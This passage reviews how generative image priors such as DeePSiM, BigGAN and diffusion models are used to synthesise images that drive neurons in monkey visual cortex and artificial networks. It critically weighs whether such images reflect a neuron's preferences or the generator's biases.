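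Some images also contained the same oddly shaped patch to the right of centre, which appeared in some searches on artificial neurons too. Ponce and colleagues recognised it as an artefact of the generator and disregarded it. A subtler artefact would be harder to spot, because every image would come from the same generator.

### How DeePSiM and BigGAN differ

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce ran two searches side by side for each neuron, one with the fc6 DeePSiM generator and one with BigGAN. The version of BigGAN they used takes a code of 256 numbers, half for the category and half for variations such as pose and size. The search can use category vectors that lie between those of real categories, which produce images that blend them.

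BigGAN usually draws a recognisable object that looks like a photograph. DeePSiM tends to draw textures and fragments, especially when nothing guides it towards an object. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) attributes DeePSiM's flexibility to its training. A conventional generative adversarial network, such as BigGAN, is trained only to fool a discriminator, whereas DeePSiM was also trained to invert fc6. When DeePSiM is given codes unlike those used in training, it can produce arbitrary patterns that resemble no object.

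Wang and Ponce measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A classifier called Inception processes both sets, and the computer records the features from a late layer. It then calculates the mean of each set's features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

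Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal elements. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. A low FID means the two sets have similar features overall, but it doesn't show that any particular image looks good.

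| Set of images | FID to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, with the vectors of real categories | 10 |
| Photographs from the THINGS collection | 22 |
| Photographs from the COCO collection | 44 |
| BigGAN, with random category vectors | 44 |
| DeePSiM, with random codes | 197 |
| Pink noise | 380 |
| White noise | 416 |

Real photographs from COCO can score 44, so FID measures resemblance to ImageNet specifically. DeePSiM's score of 197 is for images generated from random codes. These codes were drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of their elements were negative, whereas fc6 never outputs a negative value. No photograph would produce such codes, and a search may end at codes that produce more natural images.

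When the researchers tested both generators on randomly chosen photographs, DeePSiM reproduced them much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to generate an object whatever the target was. DeePSiM can therefore come closer to an arbitrary picture, although BigGAN is better at producing typical ImageNet pictures.

DeePSiM's code has 16 times as many numbers as BigGAN's, but this exaggerates the difference in flexibility. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how much an image changes when its code moves a small distance v:

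(change in the image)² ≈ vᵀHv

The matrix H depends on the generator and on the starting code. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of codes, and the matching eigenvalues measure how quickly the image changes along them. In every generator studied, a few directions changed the image a great deal and most changed it very little. In searches for images that activate AlexNet neurons, using only about 500 of DeePSiM's roughly 4,100 directions did not lower the highest activation.

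### Results on artificial networks

Before recording from monkeys, Wang and Ponce compared the generators on neurons in artificial networks, running ten searches per neuron with each generator. DeePSiM reached higher activations in every layer they tested, with both evolutionary search and gradient ascent, so the result doesn't depend on one search method.

DeePSiM produced higher activations than BigGAN even in the final layer, where each neuron scores an object category. This is surprising because BigGAN was trained on these same ImageNet categories and can generate a convincing photograph of each. Wang and Ponce attribute DeePSiM's advantage to the known tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture more than shape. Another possibility is that DeePSiM is less constrained, so its images can exploit a network's weaknesses, as fooling images do. Higher activation alone can't distinguish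 these explanations.

DeePSiM's advantage over BigGAN shrank with depth. In a robust ResNet-50, the gap was smaller in the output layer than in earlier layers. DeePSiM also took longer to overtake BigGAN in deeper layers.

In 2016, DGN-AM produced poor images for an ordinary ResNet-50. In the results above, the same CaffeNet-based generator, DeePSiM, activated neurons in the robust ResNet-50 more strongly than the far more photorealistic BigGAN did. Replacing DeePSiM with BigGAN might therefore have made the 2016 images look better but activate their target neurons less, although the two ResNet-50s differ because only one was trained for robustness.

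### Results along the visual pathway

Wang and Ponce ran the paired searches on neurons in two macaques, recording from V1, V4 (an intermediate stage) and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT). They mixed images from both searches at random, so a change in the monkey's alertness or the recording quality would affect both generators. They excluded short or unstable sessions, which left 154 of 170. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two generations (p < 0.01).

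| Area | DeePSiM successes | BigGAN successes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The contrast in V1 is striking, but it rests on only ten sessions and depends partly on the threshold. With p < 0.05, two of the ten BigGAN searches count as successful. The criterion also puts BigGAN at a disadvantage, because its first images activated neurons in all three areas more strongly than DeePSiM's did, leaving less room for improvement.

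Comparing final firing rates avoids this problem and leads to much the same conclusion. DeePSiM's final images activated V1 and V4 neurons more strongly than BigGAN's did. In PIT the two generators did not differ significantly overall, though BigGAN was slightly ahead in one of the two monkeys.

DeePSiM's success rate fell from 100% in V1 to 63% in PIT, but it wasn't necessarily worse at producing images that PIT neurons prefer. When one generator succeeded on a PIT neuron, the other was more likely to succeed too, which suggests that some neurons were harder to drive or record. BigGAN's success rate rose from V1 to PIT despite this difficulty, which is better evidence that BigGAN suits later neurons more than early ones.

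In PIT sessions where both searches succeeded, BigGAN also improved faster, taking an average of 17.7 generations to reach 80% of its improvement, compared with 22.3 for DeePSiM. DeePSiM's images produced stronger activity in PIT between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, while BigGAN's produced stronger activity from 110 milliseconds onwards. Average firing rates hide this difference, so equally strong responses to two images may still differ in timing.

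A search can fail because the generator cannot produce a suitable image or because the search has not found one. Wang and Ponce investigated these two explanations for BigGAN in further experiments with four monkeys. They took the final code of a search, moved away from it in 10 to 20 directions, and recorded how the firing rate changed. The rate should fall on both sides of the code if the search has reached a local peak, but if it keeps rising in one direction, there is a better image further along.

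After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the neuron showed a peak and 12% showed a steady slope. After weaker searches, 25% showed a peak and 36% a steady slope. Some of BigGAN's poor results may therefore be due to incomplete searches. Even a clear peak is only the best of the nearby images that BigGAN can generate.

### Different pictures with similar parts

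The two generators often produced very different pictures for the same neurons. At one PIT site, the DeePSiM search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass. Both sets of images led to similar firing rates. The bird's neck has a curved edge similar to the one in the DeePSiM image, so the neurons may respond to that edge rather than to birds. At another site, DeePSiM produced a jumble of colours and BigGAN a dark, rounded object, but both pictures had an orange-red feature in the same place.

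Wang and Ponce looked for such common parts across many sites. For each search, they divided the images into a grid and tested how well AlexNet's features at each position predicted the recorded responses, which gave a map of the regions that seemed to matter. The median correlation between the DeePSiM and BigGAN maps was 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites. The maps show where in the image the response depends on the features, so their agreement is only indirect evidence that the features themselves are alike.

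Wang and Ponce found a much smaller effect when they compared whole images. They used features from the robust ResNet-50 to score the similarity between the best DeePSiM and BigGAN images. Similarity averaged 0.414 for pairs from the same session and 0.397 for pairs from different sessions (p = 0.009). With standard deviations of about 0.08, the two distributions overlap almost completely. If both are roughly bell-shaped, a random same-session pair would score higher than a random different-session pair only about 56% of the time.

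The small p-value is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the pairs are not independent. Each session's images appear in hundreds of the 23,562 (154 × 153) unmatched pairs. Many of these pairs also combine different brain areas, so some of the extra similarity between matched images might reflect what an area's neurons have in common rather than the preference of one site. However, the matched pairs include sessions in which a search failed, which would tend to lower their average similarity.

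A neuron could respond equally to such different pictures for two reasons. It may respond to several unrelated things, with each generator finding a different one, or it may respond to a small feature that both pictures contain. Wang and Ponce favour the second explanation, and the maps and individual examples support it. The low similarity of the whole images fits both explanations, because most of each picture could be irrelevant to the neuron.

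### Matching the generator to the layer

A more photorealistic generator can be worse for studying a neuron. BigGAN can generate convincing animals, but this helped little with V1 neurons, because the search needed to adjust edges and textures. This supports using an older DeePSiM generator, as *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* does.

Photorealism can also make the result harder to interpret. Someone who saw only the bird on grass would probably conclude that the site responds to birds. The curved brown surface looks less natural, but it suggests a simpler hypothesis, which an experimenter could test by showing curved edges without a bird.

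The choice of generator is less clear for later neurons. BigGAN was faster in PIT and its images produced more of the late activity, but its final images were not significantly better overall. In artificial networks, DeePSiM stayed ahead even in the output layer. The evidence suggests that BigGAN becomes more competitive in later layers, but not that it becomes better than DeePSiM. Using both is safer, because features that appear with both are less likely to come from the biases of one generator.

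It is harder to say which property of the generators makes the difference. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that DeePSiM and BigGAN differ in architecture, training objective and the features they represent, and that their experiments did not separate these factors. Texture may therefore not be the cause of the results, even though "texture against object" is a convenient description of the images.

One possible cause is that DeePSiM is easier to search. Wang and Ponce argue that this would have given DeePSiM an advantage in every area, but its advantage disappeared in PIT. Ease of search is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could still affect the size of the gaps. Both searches used CMA-ES, with a smaller step for BigGAN. In 2021, Wang and Ponce had obtained higher activations from BigGAN by also adapting the steps to the directions that change its images most. The 2026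 experiments used a version of this refinement for DeePSiM but apparently not for BigGAN.

Wang and Ponce propose varying the layers or training objectives one at a time, and extending the comparison to diffusion models. The eight DeePSiM generators that Xiao and Kreiman compared on artificial neurons are a possible starting point, because their designs are similar. Comparing them in V1, V4 and PIT would show whether neurons in later areas respond better to generators built on later layers, without the result being confounded by the many other differences between DeePSiM and BigGAN.

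## Diffusion models as the image prior

DeePSiM and BigGAN turn a code into an image in one pass. A diffusion model builds its image gradually from noise, so a target neuron can influence the result at several steps. The best-known diffusion model is Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions.

### How a diffusion model draws

Training begins with a photograph, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

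x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number t sets the noise level. As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the photograph disappears into the noise. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy image and t.

To draw a new image, the computer starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the computer removes part of it, usually adding back a little fresh noise. After enough steps, the result resembles the training images.

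The prediction, ε̂, also gives an estimate of the finished image at any stage:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.5, the noise is 1, and the two square roots are 0.6 and 0.8. The noisy value is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate is (1.1 − 0.72) / 0.6, or about 0.63, which is fairly close to the true value. Estimates are unreliable near the start of the process, when the square roots might be 0.1 and 0.995, because the same error of 0.1 in the predicted noise would shift the estimate by about 1.

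Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a latent, a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. The prompt enters through the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. PPGN was a forerunner of this approach. Its learned prior also came from a network that removes noise, but that network worked on CaffeNet's fc6 codes.

### Steering with a neuron's gradient

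In 2023, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues introduced EGG, a way of steering the diffusion process, in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*.

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image.
2. The computer uses this prediction to estimate the finished image, x̂₀.
3. The target network processes the estimate, and the computer reads off the chosen neuron's activation.
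4. Working backwards, the computer calculates how the activation depends on the noisy image, and rescales this gradient, g, to a length of 1.
5. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the predicted noise and then takes an ordinary denoising step.

In symbols, the altered prediction is

ε̃ = ε̂ − λ · g/‖g‖, where g = ∂a(x̂₀)/∂x_t

Subtracting the gradient from the predicted noise makes the step preserve or strengthen whatever excites the neuron. A larger λ gives the neuron more influence relative to the diffusion model.

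Step 2 includes the estimate because the target has usually learned from clean images. Classifier guidance, an older technique, needs a classifier trained on noisy images. To train a model of brain cells this way, researchers would have to show noisy images to the animals. They can use EGG with an existing target network and diffusion model without retraining either.

Unlike DGN-AM's generator, a diffusion model doesn't learn by inverting a classifier's features. It should therefore help if the ResNet images in 2016 were poor because ResNet differed too much from the encoder. It may not help if the cause was erratic gradients, because the gradient still has to pass back through the whole target network.

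Rescaling the gradient also fixes a problem with DGN-AM, in which the same λ has less effect on a network with larger activations. But the diffusion model has its own biases, which come from its training images. EGG's diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned images from the web.

### Images scored by a different architecture

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested EGG on two models that predict the responses of 1,244 neurons in macaque V4. The first takes features from a robust ResNet-50 pretrained to classify photographs, and reads each neuron's response from one learned position in the image. The second is a four-layer convolutional network trained from scratch on the recordings. It uses attention, so the position that matters to a neuron can change from image to image. The attention model predicted responses to new images about 12% better.

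The researchers picked 90 neurons at random from those that both models predicted reasonably well. For each neuron they made images with EGG and with plain gradient ascent on the pixels, using a blurred gradient to limit noise. They kept the best of three attempts. They then scored the images with separately trained models, some with the same architecture as the model used to make the images and some with the other architecture.

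| Model that scored the images | Method | Mean activation, images made with the same architecture | Mean activation, images made with the other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Gradient ascent | 7.59 | 5.51 |
| Attention | EGG | 10.56 | 6.53 |
| ResNet | Gradient ascent | 11.43 | 4.42 |
| ResNet | EGG | 11.76 | 5.50 |

EGG raised activation in the model with the other architecture by 19% in one direction and 24% in the other, both statistically significant gains. Its images therefore relied less on the quirks of a single model. Activation was still much lower across architectures than within one. Images made with the ResNet model activated the attention model only 62% as strongly as images made with another attention model did, and the figure in the other direction was 47%.

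This experiment moves finished images from one network to another, as the early tests on fooling images did. It doesn't show that the same procedure works equally well for both targets. The ResNet model used λ = 10 and 100 denoising steps, while the attention model used λ = 5 and 50 steps. Since EGG rescales the gradient, a difference in activation size can't explain why the two models needed different values of λ.

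The scores also come from models, and Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did not show these images to monkeys. There is some reason to trust the attention model's scores, because they found that it predicted real neurons' responses to 48 earlier synthetic images better than the ResNet model did, even though the ResNet model had been used to make those images. But both models were trained on the same recordings and may share errors. A reviewer of *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, the study that supplied the recordings, objected that its preferred images might reflect the dataset's statistics and the one architecture it used, ResNet-50. The cross-architecture scores partly answer this objection, because they show that part of the effect remains when the model changes.

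With EGG, the attention model's images looked more complex and natural than with gradient ascent, and more like the ResNet model's. Gradient ascent may have hidden a real similarity between the two models, or the shared diffusion model may have made their images look alike. To avoid this kind of bias, *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* searched without any natural-image constraint and accepted that the results might be hard to recognise.

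The attention model's images still usually covered a smaller area, with an average measured width of 49.6 against 55.4. This could be a real difference between the models, although the different settings may have contributed.

Lowering λ can make the images more natural. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 5 and 10 for 150 neurons with the ResNet model, and found that larger values gave higher predicted responses. An EGG image therefore depends on how the experimenter balances naturalness against predicted response, and this choice can make two networks look more or less alike. EGG was also faster than gradient ascent, taking 46 seconds per image compared with 219.

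### Optimising the inputs of Stable Diffusion

EGG adjusts the image while it forms, whereas *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) lets Stable Diffusion finish the image and then adjusts the inputs that produced it.

Stable Diffusion makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the encoded prompt, C, and one with an encoding of an empty prompt, ∅. It exaggerates the difference between them:

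ε̂ = ε(∅) + w · (ε(C) − ε(∅))

With w above 1, the image follows the prompt more closely. DiG-IN treats the starting noise, z_T, and both encodings as adjustable, and allows the encodings to differ from step to step:

maximise over z_T, C_t and ∅_t: a(D(z₀))

Here z₀ is the finished latent and D is the decoder. The target receives only the finished image, and the gradient runs back through the target, the decoder and every denoising step. This method doesn't need the estimate x̂₀, so early estimation errors don't misdirect the search, but the calculation is much longer.

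The search also has many more variables than DGN-AM's. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers and the encoding of a single prompt has 59,136, whereas a DGN-AM code has 4,096. After optimisation, the encodings need not match any sentence. The result will probably be close to a natural image if the search starts from a sensible prompt and stays near it, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

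Augustin and colleagues replaced the activation a with several other objectives. They visualised single neurons and spurious features, meaning cues such as a typical background that happen to accompany a category. They also altered photographs until the classifier's decision changed, and searched for images on which two classifiers disagree as strongly as possible, with one giving a category a high score and the other a low one.

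The disagreement search comes closest to the fair comparison of networks that Nguyen and colleagues wanted from a general prior, because both classifiers score the same image. The generator still limits which disagreements the search can find, but a large gap between the two scores for an image reflects a difference between the classifiers. Augustin and colleagues used this search to confirm that adversarially robust classifiers rely more on shape, and to find systematic errors in classifiers based on CLIP. These classifiers assign an image to the category whose written description matches it best, and have no output neurons trained on the categories.

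The classifiers included vision transformers (among them EVA02), CLIP and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows some design choices from transformers. This extends generator-based visualisation beyond the convolutional targets of DGN-AM and XDream. The individual neurons, however, came from a ResNet-50 and an SE-ResNet, a variant that learns to strengthen or weaken whole groups of features. The transformer and CLIP results are for category scores, which are easier to visualise than hidden neurons because a prompt can name the category. They are therefore weak evidence about whether the method would work for a hidden neuron in a transformer.

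Stable Diffusion may give CLIP targets an advantage similar to the one CaffeNet has with DGN-AM. It encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, which was trained together with a CLIP image encoder. If the target is that image encoder or a close relative, it already shares a way of representing pictures and words with part of the generator. This is an inference from Stable Diffusion's design, and one could test it by visualising CLIP models and ordinary classifiers with a second diffusion model that uses a different text encoder.

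### Searching for a prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, gave the search much less freedom by adjusting only the prompt. In its simplest form, this "soft prompt" is a list of numbers that takes the place of a single word and need not correspond to any real one.

If the starting noise stays the same throughout the search, the soft prompt becomes tailored to it and stops working with other noise. Pennisi and colleagues therefore drew new noise at every step of the search. They optimised the prompt so that its images activate the neuron on average, so one prompt yields many different images. They used a faster diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, because the gradient has to pass through all of them.

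Pennisi and colleagues first targeted CaffeNet, which allowed a comparison with DGN-AM on the network that suits DGN-AM best. They compared the images by eye and judged their own to be of higher quality than those of DGN-AM and two methods with hand-designed priors.

For "flagpole", DiffExplainer generated the flag of the United States, and for "dog sled" it generated dogs, snow and trees. For "bee" it generated flowers and no bee, whereas DGN-AM generated bees. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that DGN-AM can only reproduce the data its generator learned from, and so may hide a classifier's reliance on flowers to recognise bees.

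If the flower images produce a high "bee" score without a bee, that would show that flowers are sufficient for the classifier. It wouldn't show that DGN-AM's bees are wrong, because a neuron can respond to both. The comparison doesn't include activations for either set of images or for photographs of bees without flowers, so we can't tell which set better represents what the neuron responds to.

The training-data explanation is also too simple. Wang and Ponce found that DeePSiM can draw textures and fragments that resemble no photograph, so it isn't confined to typical ImageNet pictures. Stable Diffusion also has its own training data. A search through prompts may end at "flower" partly because flowers are easy to reach from its starting point, or because Stable Diffusion draws them more reliably than bees.

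A better test of DiffExplainer used a classifier with a known bias. Pennisi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to estimate age from photographs of faces, using a training set in which each age range came from a single ethnic group. The faces that DiffExplainer generated for each age range showed the matching ethnic group. The test was fairly easy, though, because the bias was extreme and Stable Diffusion draws faces well.

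Most of the other tests used a robust ResNet-50 and 90 ImageNet categories. For each category, the Salient ImageNet dataset lists the five hidden neurons that matter most, and people have labelled each one as responding to the object (core) or to something that accompanies it (spurious). DiffExplainer made an image for each neuron, and a second program labelled the neuron based on how much of the image the object occupied. For animals, the program's labels agreed with the human ones in more than 80% of cases where all five neurons were core or all five were spurious. In mixed categories, agreement fell to about 50%, close to chance.

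Pennisi and colleagues attribute the low figure to the human labels, which come from heatmaps that often cover several features at once, but the method may also be a cause. The search for these images maximised the category's score together with the neuron's activation, because a neuron near the end of the network usually contributes to several categories. Five neurons from the same category will therefore tend to get similar images even if they respond to different things. This would do much more harm in a mixed category than in a uniform one.

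In one study, 100 computer science students rated how closely synthetic images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images scored 3.08 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.40 for images from feature attack, which changes a photograph's pixels to activate a neuron more strongly. The study didn't include DGN-AM, and 3.08 is only just above the middle of the scale.

DiffExplainer was applied to both CaffeNet and ResNet-50, but for different purposes and with different measures, so the experiments don't show whether it works equally well on the two networks. Its main failure is instability. Depending on the random starting point, the search sometimes settled on a poor local solution and produced unclear images.

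### Real words in place of soft prompts

Because people can't read soft prompts, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricted the search to real words. It put a soft prompt in front of a sentence with gaps, which the language model BERT filled in. Stable Diffusion generated an image from the completed sentence, the classifier scored the image, and the gradient of the score adjusted the soft prompt. The Gumbel-softmax allowed the gradient to pass through the choice of a word.

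At first, the gradient that reached the soft prompt was too small, and the search made slow progress or none. Nguyen and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in very deep target networks, but here the gradient also has to pass through a diffusion model and two text networks. Carnemolla and colleagues solved the problem by adding a second objective. Their program records which word has been associated with the highest average activation so far and rewards BERT directly for choosing it, so this signal doesn't have to pass through the diffusion model.

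The prompts were compared on 30 ImageNet categories, half with core features and half with spurious ones. For each category, the comparison counted how many of 100 generated images activated the feature.

| Prompt | Spurious | Core | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption of a DiffExplainer image | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
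| DEXTER, several words | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER, several words, without the second objective | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER, one word | 34.0 | 53.9 | 43.9 |

For the core categories, DEXTER did almost no better than prompting with the category name alone, which uses no search and no information from the classifier. Stable Diffusion can draw the object from its name, and the classifier recognises it. So when the prior can generate images from text, a clear, strongly activating image of an output neuron's category is weak evidence about that neuron. DEXTER helped more on the spurious categories, where it raised the score from 43.1 to 63.0, but results varied widely between categories and each average covers only 15 of them.

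The third row of the table is unfair to DiffExplainer as an image-making method because it tests captions of the images, and a caption loses much of what a soft prompt can express. In a study with 100 online workers, DEXTER's images matched the highlighted parts of photographs better in meaning and context, while DiffExplainer's did better in shape, texture and colour. If a hidden neuron responds to a texture that has no common name, a search restricted to real words will probably describe it badly.

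Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether the language model or the diffusion model was biasing the result. They started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger category, and report that DEXTER recovered features of the right category each time. This shows that the search can succeed despite a misleading first word, but it doesn't rule out a bias that the diffusion model applies to every image of a tiger.

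Their main neuron images came from the robust ResNet-50. These included images for its five most important neurons for "dog sled", none of which showed a sled. They also compared a vision transformer, AlexNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 and the robust one on ImageNet categories, using written reports in which a language model summarises a program's captions of 50 synthetic images. The comparison shows that the procedure runs on very different architectures, but it doesn't include the activations needed to tell where the procedure works best. A report can read fluently even if its images activate one network much more weakly than another.

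### When the target is a diffusion model

The studies described so far use a diffusion model to generate images for another network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) instead studies the diffusion model itself. It visualises one layer in the denoising network of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles.

A hidden neuron of a diffusion model may respond to different things at different noise levels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore recorded how often each neuron was among the 20 most active at each level, chose up to three peaks, and made separate images for each peak. To make an image, they searched for a latent z that strongly activated the neuron at that peak's noise level. Because the network expects a noisy input, they could mix fresh noise into z before every pass, but this helped only some features. They ran the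 search with and without the added noise and reported the better result.

They compared two kinds of target, raw channels and features of a sparse autoencoder. A raw channel is one neuron's pattern repeated across the image. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct the layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It is meant to separate concepts that a single channel mixes together.

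The images for raw channels were mostly hard to interpret. One channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and fur. Another gave butterfly shapes at the lowest noise level, but at two other levels it gave noise that changed with each random start. Both channels still reached much higher activations than in normal operation (14.3 compared with 3 to 5, and 11.7 compared with 2.5 to 3.5), so the images were super stimuli despite their poor visual quality.

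Many features of the sparse autoencoder gave clearer results. Every peak of one feature showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The training images that activated it had no object in common, but they shared this diagonal composition, which would have been hard to notice in those images alone. Another feature produced human figures at two of its three peaks.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the improvement to the sparse autoencoder. That is plausible, since the training-set images were also more uniform for its features. But they also tuned the settings for each kind of target separately, by eye, and ended up with different penalties and a much stronger starting push for the autoencoder's features. All the results come from one layer of one model, so they don't show that these settings would suit another layer or model.

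### Whether the decoder acts as a prior

Szokalski and Modrzejewski left Stable Diffusion's decoder out of the search, so it doesn't play the role of DGN-AM's generator, though both are learned networks that turn numbers into an image. The gradient runs only from the chosen layer back to the latent. The decoder just turns the final latent into an image for a person to look at, so it cannot filter out changes made during the search.

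They left out the decoder because including it would have made the search about ten times slower, and because they regard its layers as a source of the checkerboard patterns that spoil the gradient. In DGN-AM, the generator instead removes such patterns. The difference may come from the codes. A Stable Diffusion latent describes the image location by location, as do the convolutional codes that gave DGN-AM worse images, so a search can fill the latent with noise almost as easily as it can fill the pixels.

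The decoder still influenced the result indirectly. It works properly only for values between about −3 and 3, so the search penalised values outside that range, much as DGN-AM clips its codes. The decoder also gives the final picture its colours and fine texture, some of which may not affect the neuron's activation.

The starting image was the learned prior that mattered most. To make it, Szokalski and Modrzejewski strengthened the chosen feature while the diffusion model generated an image, then encoded that image as the first latent. Without this starting image, every test search for both kinds of target ended in high-frequency noise.

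This could make the result circular, since the model being studied supplies the starting picture for its own visualisation. Strengthening the feature gave mostly uniform grey-blue pictures, so the human figure must have appeared during the search, which is evidence against a simple version of that worry. At the third peak, though, the search returned plain images that resembled the starting picture, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the strongest peak. Those images may show little beyond their starting point.

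Repeating the search with other random numbers can't fully establish whether the human figures reflect the feature itself, because every starting picture comes from strengthening that same feature. A stricter test would start the search for the human-figure feature from pictures made for other features or from unrelated photographs. If figures still appeared, they would be much more likely to reflect the feature.

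## Whether an image shows the neuron's preference or the generator's

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues argued that synthetic images help to show whether a neuron that responds to photographs of lawn mowers on grass is responding partly to the grass. If an image made from scratch for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, they wrote, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to it. This only follows if the grass is there because of the neuron. It could also come from DGN-AM's generator, which learned from ImageNet photographs, where mowers presumably tend to stand on grass.

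### How a generator can add to an image

A generator can produce only some images, so a visualisation may reflect the generator rather than the neuron. In an extreme case, *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) uses a generator of faces to visualise neurons in a classifier of celebrity photographs, which confines the search to images of faces. If one of these neurons responded only to a dark curve, its image would still be a face. The paper says that people usually want a prior to add as little bias as possible, and calls generative models an interesting exception.

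The limits of a more general generator are harder to see. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied generative adversarial networks trained to generate images of bedrooms and churches. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, and compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. The church generator drew too few people, cars and fences. They then searched for the closest image the generator could make to a given photograph. When the photograph had a large human figure, the reconstruction showed the scene without it. The generator left objects out entirely instead of blurring or distorting them, so someone who saw only its output would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

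The DeePSiM generators may leave out less, because their training penalised any omission that changed CaffeNet's features. Bau and colleagues did not test them.

The search returns the best image it can find within the generator's range. As in the three-pixel example, the result doesn't show how much better an image outside that range would have been.

Finally, the generator determines any part of the image that doesn't affect the neuron's activation. If the activation depends on the mower and not at all on the ground, then grass, concrete and snow all give the same activation, and the image will show whichever the generator most readily produces under a mower.

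In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe the generator as a general "painter" that should faithfully portray what the target network has learned, whether or not people can recognise it. But in PPGN's probabilistic account, which the survey also presents, the search favours images with a high p(x) · p(y|x), so the picture depends on the prior, p(x), as well as the classifier, p(y|x). Suppose the classifier gives a mower on concrete 0.9 and a mower on grass 0.8, but the prior makes the grass image ten times as probable. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 8, so the search will favour grass despite its lower classifier score.

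A natural-looking image may therefore owe much of its appearance to the generator. It may still be accurate, since the neuron may respond to the grass as well. Olah and colleagues warn that strong priors risk misleading correlations of this kind, while weak priors avoid them but produce images less connected to real use. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still call uncertainty about whether an image reflects the neuron or the generator a key drawback of generative priors.

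### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2016 and tested it. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's design, each on 2,000 categories. The first 1,000 contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other 1,000 altered ones, with a different alteration for each network. They then used the usual generator to visualise the output neurons for both sets of categories.

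| Alteration | How the researchers made it | DGN-AM images for the altered categories |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled quarters | Cut each photograph into four and rejoined the pieces in random order | Cut-up objects |
| Reordered colours | Changed the order of the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green | Objects in the altered colours |
| Blur | Applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 3 | Objects with washed-out details |

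The colour change turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. The images for neurons of the ordinary categories often had coherent objects, realistic colours and sharp textures. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the images closely reflect what the neurons learned, and that their structure, colour and sharpness don't come only from the prior.

The experiment is well designed because the two halves of each network share the same hidden layers and use the same generator, so the main difference between them is the output neuron. If the generator alone determined an image's layout, colour and sharpness, the images for the two halves would look alike. They do not, so the experiment rules out this extreme version of the worry.

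The experiment is weaker evidence about an ordinary classifier. To tell a normal brambling from a shuffled one, these networks had to use the arrangement of the parts. A network with only the 1,000 ordinary categories is not trained to make that distinction, so its brambling neuron might respond almost equally to both arrangements, and the generator might then draw a whole bird by default. The experiment shows that the generator can draw either arrangement when the neuron distinguishes between them. Nguyen and colleagues go further and cite it as evidence that the global structure in their CaffeNet images does not come from the prior. The canonical-image experiment has the same weakness. A simple test would be to shuffle the quarters of some brambling photographs and show them to the original CaffeNet. If the neuron's activation hardly fell, the structure in its whole-bird images would come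 largely from the generator.

The alterations also affect the entire image and are obvious at a glance, so they provide little evidence about particular additions, such as whether the generator puts people on television screens. The researchers judged the results by eye and didn't report how often the alteration was visible. One could instead mix the images from both halves and ask people who don't know the source of each image to sort them. Guessing would give 50% correct, so the score would measure how reliably people can see the alteration.

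For transfer, the choice of target network matters more. All three networks had the same architecture as the encoder, and the paper doesn't report repeating the test on GoogLeNet or ResNet. If the generator suits those networks less well, it could contribute more to their images. Training a ResNet-50 on the same 2,000 categories would test this directly. If the alterations were clearly visible in the ResNet-50's images, that would be good evidence that the CaffeNet-based generator can show what a network with a different architecture has learned, even if the images looked worse than CaffeNet's.

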